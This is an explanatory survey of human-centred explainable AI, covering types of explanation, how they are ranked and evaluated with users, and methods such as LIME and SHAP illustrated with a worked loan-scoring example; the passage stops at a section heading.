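# Types of explanation in human-centred explainable AI and how their effects on users are evaluated

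## What explainable AI is, and a loan decision to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people an understandable account of an AI system's outputs or of how the whole system works. The account may be a bar chart of the factors behind one decision, a similar past case, a short rule or an answer from a chatbot. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 65 user studies, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) quoted one definition that treats XAI as a set of machine learning techniques and another that covers any AI that gives its audience clear details or reasons for how it functions. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) used the term for all technical means of making AI understandable to people. They included information about training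 data, accuracy and uncertainty, as well as accounts of a model's internals, because users often want to understand the system as a whole.

### The loan model

A model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an output. Each fact, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph, is called an input feature. The output is called a prediction, even when it is not about the future, as when a model labels a photograph "spider". In machine learning, programmers run a training algorithm instead of writing the procedure step by step. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases.

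Take an invented lender whose model gives every applicant a score, s:

s = −1.0 + 0.05 × income − 0.06 × debt ratio + 0.10 × years in job − 0.50 × missed payments

Income is in thousands, and the debt ratio is debt as a percentage of income. The lender approves the loan if s is at least 0. Each multiplier is a weight, and its sign shows whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the score. The table shows the calculation for one applicant and for the average applicant.

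| Term | Applicant | Adds to s | Average applicant | Adds to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |
| Income (thousands) | 40 | +2.0 | 50 | +2.5 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 35 | −2.1 | 25 | −1.5 |
| Years in job | 3 | +0.3 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Score | | −1.3 (refused) | | 0.3 (approved) |

The average applicant is only a reference point, since nobody misses four-tenths of a payment.

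Real lending models are rarely this simple. For a user study in *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of connected calculations, to serve as a credit model. They kept only six of the 23 features in their data so as not to overload the participants. Even in a network of that size, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others, so no single weight describes it. In the loan formula, by contrast, an extra thousand of income adds 0.05 to everybody's score. The formula is much simpler than a modern system, but it is a useful example because readers can check by hand whether an explanation of the refusal is true.

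### Black boxes and the two ways round them

People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens between. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguished two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as a deep neural network usually is even when its owner publishes every number in it, or it may be proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is a black box of the second kind, and the loan formula would be too if the lender kept it secret.

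One way to avoid the problem is to use an interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that people can follow it, such as a small decision tree, a short list of if-then rules or a sum of a few weighted features. The alternative is to keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. Many post-hoc procedures vary the inputs, record how the outputs change and fit a simpler model to the pattern, without examining the original model's internal workings.

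Whether the second way is ever necessary depends largely on accuracy. Rudin rejected the common assumption among researchers that the most accurate models are the least interpretable, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with named columns. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent, but being able to interpret the results exposed errors in the data and led to better predictions. She also reported that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Liao and Varshney agreed with her about well-structured data, but added that developers often choose opaque models anyway because they perform well on the dataset at hand, take less work to prepare features for, or are available ready-made.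 Rudin's case is strong for a loan decision based on four columns of data. It is weaker for photographs, where she granted that deep learning has large performance gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

A simple form doesn't guarantee that people can follow a model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out that nobody can comprehend a weighted sum in which hundreds or thousands of features matter, even if every weight is visible. The paper also introduced LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods, which explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on slightly altered versions of the same case. In one demonstration, a text classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it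 relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

Attempts to explain AI systems predate machine learning's recent success. Expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could print a trace of the steps behind a conclusion, but according to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users enough to understand the system. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its four-year XAI programme in May 2017, with 11 teams building explainable models and interfaces and one more working on the psychology of explanation. The programme was meant for end users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue. Gunning and Aha held that no automatic measure could determine whether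 an explanation works, and that researchers have to run experiments with people.

### Scope and faithfulness

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why this applicant did not get this loan. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all cases. This difference in scope is separate from the type of content an explanation carries, such as weights, examples, rules or contrasts. Some researchers rank these types by the reasoning each demands. The loan formula is a complete global explanation of the model, and every local explanation can be calculated from it. In more complicated models, a feature's importance can differ between global and local explanations. For example, if a lender's model ignored years in the job unless income was below 20, that feature would hardly matter across all applicants, but it could decide the case of somebody on a low income.

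Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Some authors call this "fidelity", but others use that word for a narrower measure, the share of cases in which a simplified stand-in gives the same output as the original model. A stand-in can score high on this measure and still mislead. Suppose most applicants with high debt ratios happen to rent their homes. The rule "renters are refused" might then reproduce nine in ten of the lender's decisions, although the lender's formula doesn't include housing. Rudin gives a more serious example. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin answered that COMPAS might depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, so the fitted model did not explain COMPAS.

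Rudin's general argument is that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model and make it unnecessary, so every post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right nine times in ten, its user cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, and Rudin concluded that people should stop relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, started from nearly the same premise, that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They proposed instead to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. This would answer Rudin's worry only if somebody could say, case by case, how far to rely on the explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg left the measures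 for doing so as a challenge to the field. They also held that researchers must test any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", including claims about the models Rudin prefers.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. To show how far the two can differ, they imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn that highlighted punctuation means an error. Yet none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its output. Good performance by users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured without any human judgement.

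### From explaining a model to making a person understand it

An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still leave its reader with a false belief. Liao and Varshney wrote that an explanation's effectiveness depends on the person who receives it, and warned that full transparency can overwhelm people. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes the field's usual practice as extracting correct information from the model, presenting it legibly and assuming that understanding will follow.

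Xuan and colleagues tested that assumption with credit decisions. They first interviewed nine people without machine learning training, who read correctly what each explanation showed but rarely noticed what it left out. One participant saw that three features had contributed negatively to a score and inferred that their values were too low and should be raised. In the loan table, the debt ratio contributes −2.1, so the same reasoning would lead the applicant to borrow more. In a larger online study with 316 participants, some received only an explanation and a brief note on what it conveyed, then answered ten questions about it. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Those who saw the importance of each feature got 49.3 per cent right overall. They scored 67.6 per cent on the four questions that the explanation could answer, which implies about 37 per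 cent on the other six. Those who saw curves of how the score changes as one feature varies got 40.1 per cent right overall. The questions deliberately probed the limits of each explanation, so these figures do not measure everyday comprehension, but they do show how readily people guess when an explanation lacks the answer.

### What "human-centred" adds

Human-centred explainable AI (XAI) is designed around the people who will use its explanations, and tested with them. Much of the case for it comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017). Miller observed that most XAI researchers relied on intuition about what makes a good explanation. The experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user, which he described as "the inmates running the asylum". Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had long studied how people explain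 things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 of their publications and drew out four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know.

- People ask for explanations against a contrast. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it.
- People select. They expect one or two causes out of a great many, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick.
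- Causes satisfy people better than probabilities. "Most applicants like you default" is a weak answer unless something accounts for the pattern.
- Explanation is social. It passes knowledge from one party to another in an interaction, and the explainer fits it to what the other person seems to believe already.

Miller divided explanation into a cognitive process (finding the causes and choosing among them), the product of that process, and a social process that conveys the product to someone else. A chart of feature weights is a product in this sense and doesn't include either process.

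The argument's evidence comes from people explaining everyday events to each other. Applying it to machines relies on the idea that users credit artificial agents with human-like traits and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. That idea needs testing, since it may hold for a talking assistant but not for a refusal letter. Knowing how people take in explanations can help a designer convey the true reason, but it can also help make a false one convincing. Miller allowed that where the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes serve better than the true cause. Jacovi and Goldberg considered a judge who reads an explanation of a defendant's predicted risk, and thought that a plausible but unfaithful one might be the worst outcome. Their objection is the stronger one wherever someone's rights are at stake.

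A more recent definition focuses on how people build the system rather than on the explanation. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, collected 330 design principles from 35 papers and sorted them into 43 categories. They concluded that human-centred XAI is a design process, rather than another explanation technique, and that it supports users' understanding through meaningful interaction suited to the context. Under this definition, the explanation emerges from the interaction between user and system. A designer following it would begin by asking refused applicants what they want to know, which may be how to qualify next time or whether the lender has the right data. The designer would expect a different answer from the lender's own staff. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes the approach similarly,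 with users and what they want at the centre of design, and adds human values and the wider social setting.

Hughes and colleagues also listed ten characteristics for the explanations themselves, including adaptable, interactive, conversational and accurate. Accuracy here includes faithfulness to the underlying model. The definition requires only "one or more" of the ten, which almost any explanation would satisfy, so what makes explainable AI human-centred under this definition is mainly the requirement to design with users. However, about 42 per cent of the principles they collected concerned the explanation algorithms and their content, while 16 per cent concerned human factors such as knowledge and bias and another 16 per cent concerned the design process.

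## How explanation types are ordered by the reasoning they require

Types of explanation differ in their reasoning complexity, which here means what a person must do with an explanation's content to understand the output. The table lists six kinds of reasoning, with examples for the refused loan applicant, whose score was −1.3 when approval required 0.

| Type | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
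| Feature weights | Reads off a weight | The debt ratio took 2.1 points off the score. |
| Examples | Generalises from cases | The lender also refused someone with an income of 42, a debt ratio of 34, three years in the job and one missed payment. |
| Rules | Applies a condition | The lender refuses anyone with an income of 45 or less, a debt ratio of 30 or more and at most five years in the job. |
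| Contrasts and counterfactuals | Compares the actual case with an alternative | With an income of 66, the applicant would have got the loan. |
| Causes | Traces cause and effect | A car loan raised the debt ratio from 13 to 35, which pulled the score down from just above 0 to −1.3. |
| Arguments | Weighs reasons for and against | The debts are a strong reason to refuse, and three years in one job is a weaker reason to approve. |

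The top-to-bottom order of the types is only for convenience. Researchers have published several other schemes. Most of these don't rank explanations, and the rest rank them by something other than the user's effort.

### Questions and forms of inference

Brian Lim and Anind Dey sorted explanations by the question a user might ask. They were working on context-aware applications, such as software that recognises whether somebody is sitting, standing or walking. Four questions are about the system's state: what its inputs are, what it has output, what else it could output and how certain it is. The other four are about its reasoning: why, why not, what if and how to.

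Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, applied these questions to machine learning more generally and added the question "when", which can be answered with examples. They also matched the questions to three aims. People who want to find what caused an output inspect the inputs and ask why or why not. Those who want to learn how the system behaves in general can check how certain it is or look at similar cases. Those who want to predict and control the system can read its rules, ask how to get a different output, or try new inputs.

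*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) also sorts explanations by the question they answer. It lists six types but does not rank them.

- How: an account of the whole model.
- Why: the features or logic behind one output.
- Why-not: the reasons for the difference between the output and what the user expected.
- What-if: the effect of changing an input or a setting of the model.
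- How-to: a change that would produce a different output.
- What-else: similar inputs that lead to the same or a similar output.

The same label can mean different things in the two lists. Lim and Dey use "what else" for the other outputs the system can produce, while Mohseni and colleagues use it for similar cases. Mohseni and colleagues also separate why-not from how-to. Lim and colleagues regard these as essentially the same question, provided the answer names the few inputs that would have to change. An answer that only gives weights doesn't name them. For example, "Your debt ratio lowered your score by 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the average applicant" shows applicants why they didn't get the loan, but not how to get it.

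Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, started from the ways people reason. Deduction, which people use when applying a rule, goes from premises to a conclusion. Induction goes from observations to a probable generalisation. Analogy, which they call a weak form of induction, goes from one case to another. Examples support both induction and analogy. Abduction goes from an observation to its most likely explanation, as when a doctor chooses the diagnosis that best accounts for the symptoms.

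Feature weights are harder to place in this order. Wang and colleagues call a list of influences "causal attribution" and treat it as broad information from which users still have to pick out the likely causes. Picking out causes looks much like abduction, so weights may leave users with a lot to work out even if they are the easiest content to read.

Wang and colleagues advised designers to choose an explanation for the reasoning it supports and the mistakes it might prevent, but they didn't rank the forms of inference. For example, a doctor who judges a patient by a misleading resemblance could see typical cases of each diagnosis, and one who overestimates a rare disease could see how common it is. The researchers tried such explanations with 14 clinicians who thought aloud while using a diagnostic tool for intensive care. Such sessions can show how doctors use explanations, but not whether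 their error rates would fall. The same four people wrote this paper and *Why these Explanations?*, so the agreement between the two frameworks is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Schemes that rank

The closest thing to a published ranking of content is the Explanation Scorecard, which Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, developed out of discussions with teams in DARPA's XAI programme. It has seven levels:

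1. the features the system looked at
2. cases it got right
3. cases it got wrong
4. the rules by which it decides
5. the reasons for its failures
6. contrasts and counterfactuals for the user to explore
7. an exchange in which the user's feedback improves the system and the user's mental model improves too

The levels rank explanations by how much they help a user build a mental model, which is the user's picture of how the system works. Hoffman and colleagues said they were not ranking difficulty. They cited the education researchers Marzano and Kendall, who argued that nobody can unambiguously order learning content by mental difficulty, because people sometimes learn complex procedures easily. The same objection applies to any ordering of explanation types by reasoning complexity.

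Specialists had trouble telling the levels apart. When two raters first scored published XAI systems independently, they agreed only about half the time. The team revised the definitions over three rounds, and discussion then settled the remaining disagreements. Most of the 34 systems scored at Level 1 or Level 6, and none received a final score of Level 5. Each system's score was the highest level that any part of its explanation reached. A system could reach Level 6 without offering anything from Levels 3 to 5, so the levels don't build on one another.

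The table compares where four of the schemes place the same content.

| Scheme | Weights | Examples | Rules | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Why, why not | When | Why, why not, how to | How to |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Why, why-not | What-else | How, why | How-to |
| Wang and colleagues | Causal attribution | Analogy, induction | Deduction | Contrast with an alternative |
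| Hoffman and colleagues | Level 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 4 | Level 6 |

Only the bottom row, the Scorecard, is a ranking, and its order matches that of the first four of the six types. It does not support the positions of the last two, causes and arguments. The Scorecard item closest to a causal explanation, the reasons for a failure, ranks below counterfactuals, and none of the four schemes has a separate category for arguments.

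The computer scientist Judea Pearl also put counterfactuals at the top, but he ranked questions by the information needed to answer them. His ladder of causation has three rungs. Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, as when high debts go with refusals. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody changed something. Counterfactuals concern how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. Data from one rung cannot in general be used to answer a question on the next without further assumptions about causes.

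For the loan formula itself, questions on the upper two rungs of Pearl's ladder, intervention and counterfactuals, require the same reasoning, because anyone can answer them by changing an input and recalculating the score. The reasoning differs when the question is about the applicant's life. Whether the applicant would have qualified without buying the car depends on what else would have been different, such as whether they could have kept the job without it. A one-line counterfactual about the formula is therefore much less demanding than its place on the top rung suggests.

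Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, ranked explanations by the processes in the AI system that they describe. They adapted the levels from research on animal behaviour and used the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. A reactive explanation describes the car's response to its immediate inputs, such as its failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. A disposition explanation gives the car's underlying goals or beliefs, such as keeping to the right lane for an approaching exit. A social explanation includes the car's prediction of what the pedestrian intended, and a cultural explanation includes its estimate of what the pedestrian expected it to do. A further type, meta-explanation, describes how the system produced the explanation itself.

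Counterfactual questions occur at several of these levels. "Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?" is a reactive question, while asking a poker program how it would have played against a larger raise is a social one. A loan model has no goals or beliefs about other people, so any explanation of its decisions is at the lowest level, however hard the applicant has to think to understand it.

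Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguished four types of explanation without ranking them: those that expose a model's mechanism, make an output understandable, support general expectations about the model's behaviour, or justify its use in a social setting. He argued that none can be reduced to another. For example, counterfactuals do not explain to a loan applicant why the lender uses a model at all.

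### Type, format, scope and interactivity

Mangold and colleagues coded the explanations in their 65 studies into five types: feature-based, example-based, rule-based, causal, and contrastive or counterfactual. They separately coded format (graphical, numerical or textual), scope (local or global), and whether users could interact with the explanation. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, also classified the explanations in 82 user studies by visual representation and level of interactivity.

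Feature-based explanations were the most common type. Forty-three studies used graphics and 49 used text, so at least 27 used both. Forty-two gave local explanations, alone or with global ones. These figures describe what researchers chose to test and do not show which explanations work best.

Changing an explanation's format need not change the reasoning. A bar 2.1 units long and the sentence "the debt ratio took 2.1 points off the score" have the same content. Wang and colleagues pointed out that many explanations are reformulations of this kind. A chatbot's answer is textual and interactive, but it may contain a weight, a similar case or a rule. An argument is a separate type because it sets out reasons for and against, whether in words or in a diagram.

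The published schemes don't always keep these properties separate. Mohseni and colleagues define "how" explanations by their scope, which is the whole model. The Scorecard leaves out format and scope, but its top two levels depend partly on interactivity. The meaning of "depth" also varies. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses it to distinguish explanations of how a model used its attributes from explanations of the model itself, whereas Hoffman and colleagues use it for the support an explanation gives to the user's thinking.

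### Three hard cases

The lender's letter might add that the model is 80 per cent certain. Anyone can read the number, but using it well requires knowing how often the model is right when it gives that figure. Lim and Dey treated certainty as a separate question, and Lim and colleagues connected it with induction. Mangold and colleagues listed confidence scores as an example of the numerical format. On the Scorecard, a case with low confidence can count as an example of failure, which is Level 3. However, a ship-monitoring system whose explanations centred on its confidence scored at Level 6, and the raters noted that its users could request more information. A confidence score is best treated as a basic fact about the output, because it doesn't explain how the model reached that output.

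Ordering explanations by type is harder to justify for decision trees shown whole, because the reasoning they require depends far more on their size and the user's task than on their type. A tree with three successive yes-or-no tests has up to eight endings, while one with ten has up to 1,024. A user can check one case in the larger tree by following ten tests, but may have to compare hundreds of endings to find the smallest change that would alter the outcome. Both trees are rule-based, call for deduction and belong at Level 4.

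The applicant can read the counterfactual about an income of 66 in a moment, but can't learn from it that an income of 60 with a debt ratio of 30 would also be enough, or that cutting the debt ratio to 13 would be enough without a change in income. Somebody who has the formula's weights can work out both. To get the income of 66 from the weights, though, the applicant would have to divide the missing 1.3 points by 0.05 and add the resulting 26 to the present income.

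*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested that kind of backward reasoning. Its 340 participants saw a model's decisions about wine quality or mushroom edibility, explained with weights, a decision tree or both. They did worse when they had to change one attribute to get a different output than when they had to predict the model's output. Since participants had the same kinds of explanation for both tasks, the added difficulty came from what they had to find out. A ready-made counterfactual would have spared them that work, so an explanation type late in the order can demand less of its user than an early one.

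Weights were not always easier than rules, either. Weights helped most with the wine data, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushroom data, where they did not. Participants predicted the model's output less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but having to recall the weights did not reduce their accuracy. These weights were multipliers that people could apply to any case, so the result may not carry over to a list of contributions to a single output, the kind of attribution that Lim and colleagues had found no way to use for prediction and control.

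People can also reason differently from the same content. In preliminary interviews with 24 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that some used the weights to approximate the sum, while others judged by the influence of individual features. Lim and Dey had seen something similar with a mobile app, whose users could learn how it would behave in a new situation either by asking "what if" or by acting out the situation and then reading the "why" explanation.

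### Whether a higher level is a better explanation

Hoffman and colleagues denied that their levels run from weaker to better explanations, and noted that a system at Level 6 is not twice as explanatory as one at Level 3. Even so, they encouraged developers to move their systems to higher levels. Their evidence was researchers' ratings of published systems, so it cannot show that users of the higher-level systems understood more.

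*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) drew on the philosophy of science to argue that different types of explanation suit different goals. A loan applicant who hopes to qualify next year may need a counterfactual explanation. An auditor checking whether the lender's formula uses a prohibited feature needs the complete list of features and weights, and a more elaborate explanation that omitted a feature would be worse.

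## Feature-based explanations and basic facts about the model

The simplest things a lender can tell the refused applicant are facts about the model: how confident it was, how often it is right and what data it uses. A chart that divides the score among the applicant's income, debts and other features is harder to understand. User studies have tested such charts more often than any other type of explanation.

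### Confidence, accuracy and data

A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it gives to the label it chose. In the loan example, a common conversion, 1 / (1 + e^−s), turns the applicant's score, s = −1.3, into a 21 per cent probability of approval, so the lender's letter could report 79 per cent confidence in the refusal. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. Developers usually estimate it on data they held back from training, but Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that the estimate may not hold for new cases. Facts about data include which features the model considers. For example, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, told participants in an income-prediction task whether the model had considered people's marital status.

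Researchers disagree about whether such facts are explanations. In Ma's survey, an explanation is anything that helps users understand the AI, including all three kinds of fact, but Ma concedes that confidence is "not a direct explanation" of how or why a model made a prediction. Mohseni and colleagues define an XAI system as one that describes the reasoning behind its decisions, which would exclude a percentage on its own. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) take the broadest view in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, calling for explanations of the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process and the model's quality, as well as its outputs.

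In the loan example, confidence alone explains little. Someone with an income of 20, a debt ratio of 5, no time in their present job and two missed payments also scores −1.3. The lender would report the same confidence of 79 per cent to both applicants, although debt contributes heavily to one refusal and hardly matters in the other. A list of the features the formula uses comes closer to an explanation, since an applicant who learns that housing is not among them can at least rule it out as a reason.

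Confidence figures affect how people respond to an AI. Participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reported less mental effort and relied on the AI more when it displayed high confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Explanations made no difference to their confidence, which they rated at 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. These measures of effort, reliance and confidence don't show whether participants understood the model better.

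### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that six existing methods, including LIME, share one form. Each starts from a base value and adds one number per feature, and the total matches or approximates the model's output.

Many charts show feature importance instead, often without the direction of each feature's effect. Such a chart can show that the debt ratio mattered to the refusal, but not whether it counted for or against the application.

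### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME from five steps:

1. Describe the case in components that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Create altered versions by removing components at random.
3. Run each version through the model and record the output.
4. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few components, to these results. Its weights are the explanation.

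In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x is the case, and πₓ(z) is the closeness of an altered version z to x. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. When g is a weighted sum,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over all the altered versions and weights each mistake by closeness, so a mistake near the original case counts more than the same mistake far away. Closeness is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the altered version z and the original case x, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. For words and image patches, Ω limits g to a chosen number of components, such as ten.

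In the loan example, if LIME fitted a weighted sum directly to the four features, it would recover the lender's four multipliers for any σ, because the lender's formula is the same weighted sum everywhere. If LIME were limited to two features, it would have to leave out the other two. For a model that behaves differently in different regions, σ can also change the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME cannot explain some models well. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason. If a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case, no weighted sum will be faithful, though LIME can measure how well g fits the altered versions and report that to the user. Ribeiro and colleagues also thought weighting by closeness made the method fairly robust to noise from the random sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*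 (2019) argued that users should not overlook the uncertainty from this sampling, since a second run on the same case can produce different weights.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time and noting how far each one moves the expected score. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its movements over every possible order:

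φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the contribution of feature i.
- n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is how many it contains. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are known, and S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added.
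- The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 4! is 24, and 0! counts as 1.

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With four features and an empty S, this share is 0! × 3! / 4!, or one quarter, because the debt ratio comes first in a quarter of the orders.

For a weighted sum whose features vary independently, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the average. The refused applicant's contributions are:

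| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 35 | 25 | −0.06 | −0.6 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −0.50 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | | −1.6 |

The average applicant's score of 0.3 is the base value, and 0.3 − 1.6 gives the applicant's −1.3.

Averaging over orders matters when features interact. Suppose the lender took off another point from anyone with both a debt ratio above 30 and a missed payment. If we start from the average applicant and swap in the real values one by one, the penalty counts towards whichever of the two features is swapped in second. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half a point of the penalty. The debt ratio's contribution becomes −1.1 and that of missed payments −0.8.

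Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given value function v, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the contributions and the base value must add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature must have a contribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's contribution must not fall. LIME can violate the first or third condition with its usual settings. The proof makes SHAP attractive to mathematicians, but it doesn't show that the applicant can use the contributions to answer their question.

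Exact calculation also becomes slow, because the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. Four features give 16 sets, and 23 give more than eight million. One common approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does but takes its weighting from the Shapley formula.

### Saliency maps

For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the attributions form a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such maps from gradients, which measure how much the score for a class, such as "spider", would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) masked parts of the image and recorded how the output changed, an approach closer to LIME's. Grad-CAM, a later, widely used method, produces coarser heatmaps from the network's internal layers. A heatmap shows where the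 important pixels are, but the viewer still has to work out what the network found there.

### Misreading the loan chart

The bars in the applicant's chart explain the difference between the applicant's score and the average applicant's 0.3, but the applicant needs to know how to reach 0. Paying off debts until the debt ratio, which has the longest bar, fell to the average of 25 would raise the score by 0.6, to −0.7, and the lender would still refuse. Even if the applicant's income also rose to the average, the score would be −0.2, still too low. The lengths of the bars also don't show which change would be easiest to make.

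In a complicated model, a chart may not show even the simpler matter of what happens if one value changes. A feature with a negative contribution might do more harm if it rose slightly and none if it rose a lot. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, gave the example of a doctor who wants to know how a change in blood pressure would alter a patient's predicted outcome. Attributions support such conclusions only when the model is simple enough, and the reader can't tell from the attribution whether it is. Günther and colleagues proposed that providers attach a card stating how stable the values are and which conclusions they support. This would put the burden on the lender, which at least has access to the model.

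Another mistake is to treat attributions as facts about the world. The lender's formula penalises debt, but that doesn't prove that debt makes people default. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined business research that used SHAP or LIME, and found that 97.8 per cent of the papers interpreted the strength of a feature's influence and 75.4 per cent its direction. Some of these interpretations may accurately describe the model. But one claim, which the review called controversial, recommended features with positive average SHAP values because they "have positive effects" on the outcome. Since professional researchers make this mistake, it is unrealistic to expect loan applicants to avoid it.

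### Baselines and related features

Contributions depend on the baseline, the case or group that the method uses for comparison. The applicant's income adds 2.0 points when measured from zero but subtracts 0.5 when measured from the average applicant. If the lender compared the applicant only with people it had approved, and their average income was 60 and their average debt ratio 20, income would contribute −1.0 and debt −0.9, so income would have the longest bar. All these figures are correct, but readers of a chart that doesn't name its baseline have to guess which comparison it shows.

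Related features cause another problem, because calculating v(S) requires a decision about how to handle the features that are still unknown. Lundberg and Lee defined it by averaging over cases that share the known values, but many programs simplify this by treating the features as independent. Suppose the lender's file also contains a credit agency's figure for the debt ratio, which always matches the lender's own but is ignored by the formula. Under the original definition, either figure reveals the other, so each gets half the contribution, −0.3. Income then has the longest bar, and a number that the lender never used appears to have counted against the applicant. Treating the features as independent correctly gives the agency's figure zero, but only by averaging over impossible applicants whose two debt ratios differ.

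Competing versions of SHAP make this choice differently. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley values and found systematic differences in properties such as faithfulness and how many features receive a noticeable share of the credit. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) reported in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that the explanations also depend on how the data represents a feature. Günther and colleagues noted that SHAP is sensitive to how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs and that an adversary can manipulate it. For instance, a dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but follows an innocent rule on impossible ones.

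### Maps that ignore the model

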